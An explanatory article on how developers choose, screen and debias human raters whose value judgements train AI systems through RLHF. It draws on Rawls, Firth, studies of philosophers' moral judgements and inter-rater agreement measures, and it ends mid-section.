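# Selecting and Debiasing Human Raters Before Automating Their Value Judgements

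## Why the choice of human raters matters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a huge amount of human writing. This alone does not make them helpful or safe, since much of that writing is neither. Developers therefore have people, called raters, compare or score a model's outputs, then train the model further to produce outputs like those the raters prefer. Some of the raters' judgements are about facts, such as whether an answer about chemistry is correct. Others are value judgements, which are about whether something is better, worse, right, wrong, fair or harmful.

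Developers ask people about particular cases because nobody has managed to write human values down as precise rules. In a 2018 talk on what social scientists could do for AI safety, Amanda Askell gave the example of the principle that one should not harm someone needlessly. Pushing someone to the ground breaks this principle if you do it while shaking their hand, but not if you do it because a car is about to hit them. Most people see the difference at once, but a programmer would have to define harm and then specify when it is justified in every situation the machine might encounter. It is easier to collect many judgements of cases and let a machine infer the pattern.

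A machine that learns from ratings also learns the raters' mistakes. One proposal is to find the most reliable raters, put them in conditions that reduce bias, and inform them well before training a machine to imitate them. The target is a considered judgement, one that a person makes with enough time, relevant information and no personal stake, and stands by on reflection.

### From ratings to an automated judge

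The standard way to use ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system to score well on a model fitted to human judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four stages. First, raters rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If more than one rater ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, on the combined rankings so that it can score any new output. Finally, reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, adjusts the language model to earn higher scores.

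In that last stage, the reward model does the scoring and the raters are no longer involved. A reward model is one kind of automated judge, meaning any model that gives value judgements in place of raters. Another kind is a language model that a developer instructs to grade outputs, sometimes against a written list of principles. Coyne notes that this grading costs far less than human rating, though critics doubt that automation preserves the care a developer took with the raters. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from people's choices, but they depend on the raters just as much.

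### The procedure in five steps

Rating how harmful a request to an AI system is, from 0 to 100, is a simple task that illustrates the whole procedure. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people in the United States each rate the same 150 requests.

1. **Choose the raters.** Li and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They gave 202 people a short test of English reading, which all 202 passed, and took the first 108 who came forward for the main task. The test checked whether people could read the requests. It did not check whether they were good judges of harm.

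2. **Prepare them.** The raters received two fixed points. A question about the weather in Seattle stood for 0, and a question about how to traffic children across borders stood for 100. Li and colleagues told them to place everything else in between according to their own values. A more ambitious design could add practice, background facts or a warning about common biases.

3. **Put the question.** Each rater saw the requests in a different random order. The median time for the task was 65 minutes, which leaves at most 26 seconds for each request.

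4. **Combine the answers.** A developer could average the 100 scores, or cut the scale into "harmful" and "not harmful" and take the majority. Li and colleagues kept the individual scores, because they wanted to study disagreement.

5. **Train a model to imitate them.** The developer fits a model to the requests and their scores, so that it can score a request that no rater has seen. Li and colleagues tested existing safety models against their ratings, and found that the models predicted the scores better after adjustment to individual raters.

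The choice of raters hardly matters for some requests, such as a question about the weather in Seattle, because almost any hundred people would agree on how to judge them. Li and colleagues found the widest disagreement on requests of moderate to fairly high harm. One was a request for the objects that the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. Raters split over this request, which might come from a researcher, a nurse or a person in distress. For requests like this, the score a model learns depends on which hundred people the developer asked. The model may then apply that score to a great many users, based on about an hour's work by each rater.

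### Noise, bias, reliability and validity

Ratings contain two kinds of error, noise and bias, which call for different remedies. Noise varies from one judgement to the next, as when a rater's finger slips or one rater is tired while another is alert, and it tends to cancel out when many judgements are averaged. Bias leans the same way each time, so averaging does not remove it. For example, if most raters have never heard of a certain kind of fraud, they will underrate requests for help with it, and adding more raters like them will not correct the error.

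A little algebra makes the difference plain. Suppose for the moment that a request has a correct harm score *v*. A rater's score is then

*x* = *v* + *b* + *e*

where *b* is the bias that the raters share and *e* is noise, which averages zero and has standard deviation *σ*. If the noise in one rater's score is independent of the noise in another's, the average of *n* scores equals *v* + *b* plus a remaining noise of typical size *σ*/√*n*. With *σ* = 20 points and a bias of 10 points, a hundred raters bring the noise down to 2 points, and ten thousand bring it down to 0.2. The bias is 10 points in both cases. A large pool of raters can therefore yield a very precise wrong answer.

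The other two terms describe the answers. Reliability is how consistently a rater answers the same question when it is asked on different occasions or worded differently. Validity is how well an answer reflects the value it is meant to measure.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two public collections of ratings for unreliable answers. In one, a rater scored the same chatbot greeting three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The other, PluriHarms, contained three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to be the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

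Ghafouri and colleagues attribute that last gap to surface wording. Ignorance could explain it equally well, since the reworded request was about maximising the reactor's power output, which someone who knows little about reactors might take for an ordinary engineering question. The percentage is also based on only three pairs. Still, the results show that inconsistent scoring is common among ordinary raters who read the same instructions, and that it isn't explained by a few careless individuals.

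Ghafouri and colleagues also split the PluriHarms raters at the median for consistency, and the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Pure noise would not produce such a gap. Part of it may come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, developers cannot assume that inconsistent scores will cancel out.

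Reliability is easier to check than validity, and a reliable answer can still be invalid. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another takes to mean emotionally supportive. Both raters can be consistent for months, but if the developer meant something else by the word, their ratings measure the wrong thing, and repeating the questions will not reveal it.

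### Why there is usually no answer key

Measuring validity directly requires an independent record of the correct answers against which to score the raters. A teacher has such a record for arithmetic, but none exists for most value judgements. A developer who had the correct harm score for every request would train the model on those scores and would not need raters.

People also disagree about what an answer key would contain. Coyne distinguishes three views of what raters are for. On the first, which he calls extension, raters apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. The designers' answers are the key, and a rater who departs from them is wrong. On the second, raters supply evidence, either about a fact, such as whether an output is harmful, or about what the community believes. A good opinion survey would come close to a key for the community's beliefs.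 On the third, raters have authority. A representative group decides how the system should behave, much as a small legislature would, and there is no separate key to score its decision against.

These views lead to very different ways of choosing raters, as two 2022 projects described by Coyne show. For InstructGPT, an early language model trained by RLHF, OpenAI tended to turn away candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic, in its early work on RLHF, chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, so it might have accepted thoughtful people with unusual opinions whom OpenAI might have rejected.

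The search for better raters fits the evidence view best, because a person can be good at detecting harm only if there is something to detect. It also makes sense under the extension view, where a better rater is one who mimics the designers more closely. Under the authority view, selecting the "best" raters would destroy the representativeness that gives the group its standing, so anyone who proposes such selection has already sided against this view.

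### Irving and Askell's research programme

The proposal to study and improve raters before automating their judgements owes much to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019). Irving and Askell started from the plan to ask people many questions about what they want, fit a model to the answers and optimise AI systems against that model. If people answered such questions accurately, only machine learning problems would remain. Irving and Askell gave four reasons why direct answers go wrong.

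Human raters can be biased in both their reasoning and their ethics, for example by favouring their own group. Quick answers tend to come from intuition, whereas Irving and Askell wanted a mixture of intuition and slow deliberation. Raters may also lack relevant knowledge, such as the details of medicine and law that can determine whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice. Their capacity is limited too, and even a well-informed rater cannot work out the best transit system for a city in a few minutes.

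The last reason is that the right answer may differ between communities. Irving and Askell illustrate this with the trust game, an experiment in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Returning at least half may be right in one community but not in another. Members of a community may also give the right answer when a researcher asks how much the second player *should* return, but a different one when asked how much most players *do* return.

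Irving and Askell held that the idea of a right answer still makes sense in all four cases. It is the answer a person would give after learning all the relevant facts, thinking for as long as necessary and correcting for known biases. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium, and similar ideas appear in older theories of an ideal observer. But Irving and Askell doubted whether the idea is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy mixture of reasoning and feeling. They also expected some disagreement between people and between cultures to remain after any amount of reflection.

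No actual rater is in that state, but some may come closer than others. Irving and Askell took their hope from superforecasters, amateurs whose predictions of world events stayed more accurate than other people's over several years. They proposed to find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way. Their main application was debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. They set out seven questions for social scientists, and noted that most of them apply to any method that learns from human judgements:

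1. **How good are people by default?** If a developer picked a rater at random and gave no training, would the resulting system behave as people want?
2. **Can researchers tell good raters from bad ones?** Possible filters, meaning rules that admit, remove or down-weight raters, compare a person's verdicts with those of other raters, of people who had more time, or of known experts.
3. **Does the ability carry over from one subject to another?** Expertise often fails to transfer, but skill in weighing arguments might.
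4. **Can training make people better?** Candidates include practice, peer review, debiasing exercises and lessons in mapping the structure of an argument.
5. **Which questions do people answer well?** Small changes of wording can matter. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the company's announcement of the paper, cites evidence that judgements of how wrong an action is can change when the word "morally" appears in the question.
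6. **Can restrictions on a debate make it easier to judge?** Calm, factual statements might help, or emotional ones might, against expectation.
7. **How can people work together to improve their judgements?** They might vote, talk a case through, or review one another's reasoning afterwards.

Majority voting magnifies whatever tendency the raters already have, as Condorcet's jury theorem shows. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of reaching the right verdict, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. A developer therefore needs some evidence that its raters are more likely to be right than wrong before relying on a majority vote.

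The third question matters even more because there is no answer key. Irving and Askell wanted filters that work without a key, but they saw that researchers need one to test whether a filter works. Their solution was to start with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the raters do not, then move gradually towards questions of value. This works only if people who judge well on the first kind of question also judge well on the second.

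Irving and Askell were fairly hopeful, largely because of a contrast between science and engineering. Most social science tries to understand people as they are in everyday life, so a laboratory that changes their behaviour spoils the result. Alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people want, aims to extract the best version of what people want, so researchers may interfere freely. They can train raters who need it and remove those who still give poor answers. They can even give up on a type of question that people answer badly, provided that the AI system does not then answer such questions confidently. Science is still needed to establish whether the interventions worked.

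They allowed raters to be removed on the condition that the filter not create too much bias of its own. OpenAI's 75% rule can create such bias because it lets in people who already think as the researchers do. A filter can also shift the result even if it doesn't select for opinions. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from the PluriHarms data, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The remaining raters were more consistent, but also stricter. Perhaps the filter removed careless people who had missed real dangers, or perhaps it removed people who weigh each case separately and are lenient more often. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering leads to a better reward model.

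Irving and Askell could not rule out needing thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions. A strict filter and a long training course would be harder to use at that scale than with fifty raters.

### Raters for current AI systems

Developers of the most capable models still use human raters, and publish little about how they pick them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July 2026, has a short passage on "crowd workers". Anthropic engages them through data work platforms to choose between outputs, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour from the model. The company commits to fair pay and safe working conditions, but does not state there how the platforms select workers or how anyone checks the quality of the workers' value judgements.

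*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what laboratories have published about their methods, found nothing about how raters were trained or screened in the 2023 report on Google's Gemini models, beyond a general assurance that data collection followed Google DeepMind's best practices. Some detail about the workforce comes from outside the companies. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational firms, cites press reports from September 2025 that workers improving Gemini at the contractor GlobalLogic lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions.

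Such conditions may affect workers' judgements as well as their welfare. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, instructions, interface design, culture and expertise among the things that change people's ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the circumstances of paid rating work could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, and that a reward model could then learn the shift as though it were a human preference. The paper presents this as a plausible, testable hypothesis, not an established effect. Testing it would require records of who the raters were and how they worked, which the companies do not publish.

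## Who might judge values better: traits, experts and the public

A developer who wants better raters needs some idea of what makes a rater better. Philosophers have long worked on this question, because anyone who builds a moral theory on people's judgements has to decide whose judgements count. Two accounts from the early 1950s are still the usual starting points. John Rawls described a competent moral judge, who could be a real person, and Roderick Firth described an ideal observer, whom no real person could match.

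### Rawls's competent judge

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) sought principles that could settle conflicts between people's interests. He planned to gather competent people's judgements on ordinary cases, then find principles that would yield the same verdict in each case whenever a competent person applied them. He therefore had to say who was competent before he knew the principles.

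Rawls gave four traits of a competent judge. The judge needs only normal intelligence. The judge knows the facts of the case and what an average intelligent person knows about the world. The judge is reasonable, which means following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, staying open to a change of mind, and trying to allow for one's own prejudices. The judge also has what Rawls called sympathetic knowledge, an understanding of what the interests at stake mean to the people who have them. This comes partly from experience and partly from imagination, and the judge must weigh each interest as carefully as if it were their own.

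None of the four traits concerns a person's opinions. If Rawls had defined competent people as those who accept certain principles, he could not have cited their agreement as a reason to accept those principles. He also refused to define competence by race, class or institution, because none of these is known to be connected with gaining knowledge. OpenAI's rule of rejecting candidates who often disagreed with its researchers is the kind of definition Rawls wanted to avoid.

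Competent people can still judge badly in bad conditions, so Rawls added seven requirements for a considered judgement:

- The judge will not suffer for the verdict.
- The judge has nothing to gain from it.
- The conflict of interests is real, and preferably familiar and not too difficult.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak.
- The judge feels certain.
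- Competent people have reached the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places.
- The verdict does not come from consciously applying an ethical principle, because Rawls wanted to test principles against it.

Rating work for AI systems fails several of these requirements. Raters often judge invented cases, hear from nobody affected and follow written instructions. The requirement that competent judges agree causes the most trouble. Rawls held that if a third of competent judges decided one way, a third the other way and the rest could not decide, none of their verdicts would count as considered judgements. If competent people disagree about the requests that split the PluriHarms raters, there are no considered judgements about those requests, in Rawls's sense, to collect. Dropping the requirement of agreement from the definition avoids this problem.

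Rawls admitted that his tests for competence were vague, but thought people could recognise a competent judge as someone they would want to decide a case affecting their own interests. Vague tests leave the tester a good deal of discretion. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, argues that from the beginning Rawls reached more doctrinaire results than such an apparently objective method should have allowed. A developer who has to decide which recruits are "reasonable" could make the same mistake.

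### Firth's ideal observer

In 1952 Firth proposed that a moral statement is a claim about how an ideal observer would react. To call an act wrong, for example, might be to say that the observer would disapprove of it. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists the observer's six characteristics: it knows every non-moral fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, has no personal interest in the matter, is dispassionate, is consistent, and is normal in all other respects.

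Firth required the observer to know every fact, even though a few would usually be enough. He could not limit it to the morally relevant facts because he would have needed a moral view to pick them out, and the observer was supposed to explain what a moral view is. Developers face a practical version of this problem, because whoever writes a page of background for raters has to decide which facts matter.

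The philosopher Jonathan Harrison pointed out that no human being fits the description of an ideal observer. Nobody can recruit one, or find out what one would say and score raters against it. Harrison also criticized Firth for leaving out the role of emotion in morality.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use a more modest version in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. They treat the disapproval of informed, rational and impartial observers only as evidence that an act is wrong. They argue that most people already accept that moral judgements should not rest on ignorance, forgetfulness, confusion, excessive emotion or bias, since people criticise their opponents for these faults. A developer can therefore ask raters to avoid them without first choosing a moral theory.

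This works better for ignorance than for emotion. Few people would defend a verdict that rests on a factual mistake, but people often disagree about how much anger is too much. Anger at cruelty can distort a judgement, but it can also make someone notice a victim whom a calmer person would overlook.

### What a recruiter could test

Some of these requirements would be easy to check in a recruit, and others would be impossible. The tests below are illustrations, because neither Rawls nor Firth was writing about hiring.

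| Requirement | Possible test | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal intelligence (Rawls) | A short reasoning test | Very little |
| Knowledge of the world and the case (Rawls) | A quiz on the facts | Relevant facts that the quiz leaves out |
| An open mind (Rawls) | Ask for the best argument against the recruit's own verdict, then supply new evidence | Whether a change of mind was an improvement |
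| Allowance for one's own prejudices (Rawls) | Change a detail such as a person's race or party and compare the verdicts | Prejudices that nobody thought to test |
| Sympathetic knowledge (Rawls) | Ask the people affected to grade the recruit's description of their interests | Whether the recruit gives those interests fair weight |
| No personal interest (Rawls and Firth) | Ask about jobs and investments, and pay the same for any verdict | Loyalty to a group, or a wish to please the employer |
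| Consistency (Firth) | Repeat questions in different words | Whether the consistent answer is right |
| Every fact, held in mind at once (Firth) | None | No human being could pass |

The easiest traits to test are intelligence and knowledge of the world, which Rawls required only in ordinary amounts. The reading test that Li and colleagues gave their recruits checked even less than these two. Sympathetic knowledge and fair weighing of interests are more distinctively moral, and a short test would measure them poorly. Choosing raters by their credentials avoids this difficulty, but it assumes that people who have studied ethics for years have acquired these traits.

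### Professional philosophers under test

Researchers can test whether long training in ethics makes people better moral judges by studying professional philosophers. They can't compare the philosophers' verdicts with known correct answers, but they can check whether the verdicts change for reasons the philosophers themselves would call irrelevant, such as the order of the questions.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested moral judgement with pairs of invented cases. The best-known pair comes from the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the boxcar's path. They gave both versions, in varying order, to philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities, who rated each action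 from extremely good to extremely bad.

People who read Push first were more likely to give the two actions the same score. Among non-academics, 68% did so when Push came first and 53% when Switch came first. The figures were 73% and 54% for philosophers, and 71% and 55% for other academics. The order affected philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics at least as much, with figures of 75% and 50%. Most people hold a fairly steady view that pushing is wrong, but their view of the switch is less firm. After condemning the push, they tend to rate the switch more harshly to match.

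The order also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first, compared with 46% after seeing Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases had an effect in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel concludes that in cases like these, philosophers use their skill mainly to find principles that justify a verdict after the fact. If he is right, a rater's fluent explanation is poor evidence that the verdict was sound.

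In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all with PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other ways of describing the case.

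The order effect remained. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants gave Switch an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. They gave Push and Switch equal scores 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. The order effects were about as large among philosophers as among other participants. Professors who specialised in ethics seemed to shift more than other philosophers, though that difference may be due to chance.

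The same participants also chose between two rescue programmes, in a type of problem made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 for certain. The other has a 1 in 4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3 in 4 chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average. Some participants read the outcomes as people saved ("200 will be saved"), and others read them as deaths ("600 will die"). Among philosophers who saw such a problem for the first time in the study, 32% chose the gamble in the "saved" wording and 79% in the "die" wording. The figures for non-philosophers were 43% and 83%.

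Telling people to reflect roughly doubled the median time they spent on the first trolley case, from 49 to 98 seconds, but did not reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among people familiar with the problems, or among philosophers who reported having held a stable opinion beforehand. Recruiters therefore cannot identify consistent raters by asking people whether their views are stable.

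The later study did not replicate the 2012 finding that the order of cases affects whether philosophers accept the doctrine of double effect. In the later study, 59% accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing it second. There is therefore stronger evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases than that it changes their principles.

Researchers have found other influences on philosophers' judgements. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested whether people judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when they imagine watching someone else do it. The change of viewpoint affected philosophers about as much as it affected other people, but in the opposite direction. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that the judgements of experts on free will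 still varied with personality.

### How far the findings reach

Some critics doubt that these shifts are mistakes. They suggest that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 will die" as "at least 600", which would make it rational to choose differently under the two wordings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem as on the first. Instead, people's answers to the second problem moved towards the usual answers to the wording they had seen first.

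Regina Rini argued in 2015 that experts who know a problem well should remember their settled answer, so those who shifted may never have had one. This matters more because the same people claimed that their intuitions were reliable. *Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"*, a reply to her article, objects that she gave no evidence for her premises. The 2015 study also counts against her suggestion, because philosophers who reported a stable opinion shifted as much as those who did not, though they may have understood "stable" differently.

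Another defence is that the test is artificial, because philosophers rarely judge several bare cases in a row, with no argument around them and no colleague to object. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the standard method of ethics against sceptics who rely on these studies. But even if philosophers reason well in their normal work, the experiments resemble the work of raters for AI systems, who judge one short case after another, as those in PluriHarms did.

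The cases are less representative. Rawls excluded invented cases and preferred familiar ones that were not too hard, and the trolley problem meets neither criterion. Philosophers may be steadier when they judge an ordinary lie or a broken promise. The percentages also describe groups, so when the share of people who score two actions equally rises from 24% to 45%, many individuals may be giving the answer they would have given in either order. The studies show that a philosophy degree is a poor way to select raters, but they don't show whether some philosophers, or some other people, are consistently steady.

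*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) reports a result more favourable to experts. This large online study compared expert ethicists with laypeople on five well-known biases. Some biases affected even the experts, but in some cases the experts had a slight advantage. Horvath and Wiegmann do not think this is enough to rescue the usual defence of philosophical expertise, that training protects philosophers from the biases found in ordinary people. They also note that other work since 2012 has confirmed the order effects in philosophers.

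Philosophers do better on some related tasks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophers scored higher than others on short mathematical problems that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer, and another in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. Both skills could help someone decide which side won a debate. A developer might therefore have more reason to hire philosophers to weigh long arguments than to give quick verdicts on short cases.

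### Superforecasters and the missing score

Irving and Askell based their hope for "superjudges" on a field in which some people really are better than others. Finding such people would matter a great deal for their debate method. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate could make good judgement better and bad judgement worse, so it would succeed only with raters above some level of ability. Irving and Askell present this threshold as an intuition that might be wrong.

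The evidence on superforecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a leader losing office by a certain date. The organisers randomly assigned some of them to a short course in probability or to a team, and both made forecasts more accurate. Each year the organisers also put the best 2% of forecasters together in elite teams. These forecasters kept their lead the next year, whereas their results should have fallen back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. Talent and the company of other good forecasters may both have contributed.

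All of these findings depend on a score. The tournament used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question can be written as

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04. If it does not happen, the score is 0.64. Lower is better, and over hundreds of questions the average separates skill from luck.

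A value judgement has no outcome *o*. If a rater scores a request 70 out of 100 for harm, no later event will show whether the correct score was 70 or 40. The three findings about forecasters therefore do not apply directly to value judgements.

Stability is the easiest trait to misread, because superforecasters were stable in their accuracy, whereas a developer can see only whether a rater's answers are stable. Someone who always gives less weight to strangers than to neighbours would look very stable, even if that weighting were a bias. Training has a similar difficulty. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback, along with social support, might succeed where instructions to reflect had failed. Forecasters could learn from their errors once events had settled the question, but on a question of value the feedback has to come from someone's opinion. When a team of raters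 converges, its members may have corrected one another's mistakes or talked one another into a shared one. In the forecasting tournament, accuracy scores could distinguish the two, but value judgements have no comparable score.

The analogy with forecasting holds better for the factual part of a value judgement. To decide how harmful a request is, a rater may need to estimate how likely the answer is to help a criminal, or how many people could get hurt. These are predictions, though usually nobody checks them, and good forecasters may well make them better than other people. The rater must then decide how bad those outcomes would be, and a record of accurate forecasts gives much less reason to trust that decision.

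### Experts or the public

Separating facts from values also clarifies the choice between an expert panel and a sample of the public. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg discuss who should get a donated kidney when patients outnumber organs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patient A would gain 12 years of life and has no dependants, while patient B would gain 9 years and has two young children. Let *w* be the number of years of life that each dependant counts for. A scores 12 and B scores 9 + 2*w*, so B should get the kidney if *w* is more than 1.5.

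Doctors can estimate the 12 and the 9 far better than the public can, but they don't learn what *w* should be in their medical training. Ethicists have thought about such questions for longer, but the studies of philosophers give little reason to expect steadier answers from them.

According to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, most kidney exchanges between living donors are based on medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and time on the waiting list. But many people in their surveys also wanted transplant centres to consider a patient's dependants, record of violent crime, and any misbehaviour that caused the kidney disease. A model trained on the judgements of transplant specialists would probably leave these factors out in every case.

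The argument for experts is strongest when laypeople would get the facts wrong or have no time to learn them. A panel can also study a case and discuss it, which is why hospitals have ethics committees. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg warn that these committees often fall short because members rarely have time to review all the information, some listen more readily to certain colleagues, and groupthink is a danger. A panel of experts would need better working conditions than many hospital committees have.

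Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give several reasons to consult the public as well. Experts often have different values from the local community, whose concerns may be valid even if the experts do not share them. The public pays for public hospitals, which gives it some claim to have its values represented. Patients can spot problems that administrators miss, and people are less inclined to support a hospital that ignores their views. Some of these reasons suggest that the public's judgement may be right, while others would hold even if the experts judged better.

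Rawls's account also gives some support to the public. He thought that people of normal intelligence have moral insight, and he wanted judges to have direct experience of as many of the interests at stake as possible. A panel of professionals with similar incomes and careers probably has a narrow range of such experience, however much its members know.

The public can also be ignorant or prejudiced. Some people would call it fair to count a patient's criminal record, and others would say it punishes the sick. A survey can show how many people hold each view, but not which view is right. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to predict what people would say if they were better informed and less biased. They take the idea from US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would reject it if they knew more. They report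 that a 1976 study confirmed his hypothesis. They accept that it would be controversial to base policy on what people would think rather than on what they do think.

Experts could supply the facts and likely consequences, and a varied group of laypeople could decide how much each consequence matters. This would use the experts' knowledge without letting them make the final value judgements. The experts would still influence the result by choosing which facts to supply, as Firth's problem with relevant facts suggests, so the panel would need experts who disagree with one another.

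A random sample of the public may also leave out the people most affected. About 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, or roughly 1 in 3,400. A hundred raters drawn at random would most likely include none. A developer could recruit such patients, but they have a personal stake in the answer, which Rawls's conditions rule out. Patients who have already had a transplant would know what the wait is like without being in the queue, though they may still favour people like themselves.

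## Testing raters without an answer key

A developer who has decided where to recruit still has to find out which recruits judge well. Without an answer key, researchers have compared raters' answers with the researchers' own answers, other raters' answers, or the same rater's earlier answers. One project asked participants to compare values and did not score the participants themselves.

### Comparing raters with the researchers

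The simplest substitute for an answer key is the researchers' own answers. They judge a set of cases, give the same cases to applicants and hire the people whose answers match. OpenAI's 75% rule for InstructGPT worked this way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues report that applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked several outputs by quality, and that they aimed for about 75% agreement on both tasks without treating that as a strict cutoff.

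Lodoen and Orchard (2025) write in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI selected raters who agreed with each other, at a rate of 76%, while Anthropic's raters agreed only 63% of the time. In Ouyang and colleagues' own description of OpenAI's test, raters were judged by their agreement with the researchers. These are different filters, because raters can agree closely with one another and still disagree with the people who hired them.

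Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers, without screening them, to see whether people who had not helped train the model would like its outputs. These raters agreed with one another about 77% of the time, compared with about 73% for the screened raters. The screening test may have brought raters' judgements closer to the researchers', but it did not make screened raters agree with one another more than unscreened raters did.

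Some research projects now screen more strictly. Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) prepared 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese for *D2VBench*, to test language models. In one, a pesticide dealer wants to switch to safer products, but his father accuses him of betraying the family's traditions and other dealers threaten a boycott. Applicants to be raters needed a master's degree, familiarity with a range of value systems and "no obvious value biases". They had to score at least 85 out of 100 on a theory test, then judge 50 sample cases and agree with the project's reference answers at a kappa above 0.75. Those who passed practised until they matched the reference answers closely enough, then took a final test of 50 cases with a threshold of 0.75.

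Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures agreement after allowing for luck. Two people who both answer "acceptable" most of the time will often agree even if neither has read the case. Cohen's formula is

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

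Suppose the experts call 40 of the 50 cases acceptable, and an applicant also calls 40 acceptable. By chance they would agree on "acceptable" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and on "unacceptable" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so *p*ₑ is 0.68. If they agree on 46 cases, *p*ₒ is 0.92 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.75. One more disagreement would lower kappa to about 0.69. An applicant who called every case acceptable would match the experts on 40 cases but have a kappa of 0.

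Scores on a 50-case test depend a good deal on luck. An applicant who agrees with the experts 92% of the time in the long run would match them on fewer than 46 cases in more than a third of attempts.

A longer test would solve that problem, but its answer key would still consist of the experts' opinions. A high kappa shows that an applicant agrees with the experts, so an applicant who notices something they overlooked loses marks. Raters for D2VBench also had to pick the action in each dilemma that best fits "universal values". An applicant who gave the pesticide dealer's duty to his father more weight than the experts did could fail a test on such choices, even after thinking carefully about them. Rejecting applicants with "value biases" raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide which values are biased.

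Having raters practise until their answers match the experts' makes this problem worse, because they learn which answers the experts prefer. Agreement among the raters is then no longer evidence that the experts were right, since the project selected and trained them to agree. This is not a fault on the view Coyne calls extension, in which raters exist to apply the designers' standards, but it is a serious one if the aim is to find people with better judgement than the designers.

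### Comparing raters with one another

Researchers who don't want to use their own answers as the standard can look at how often the raters agree with one another. Raters who know the right answer will all give it, while those who are guessing will match the others only by luck, so a rater who often agrees with the others is more likely to be well informed.

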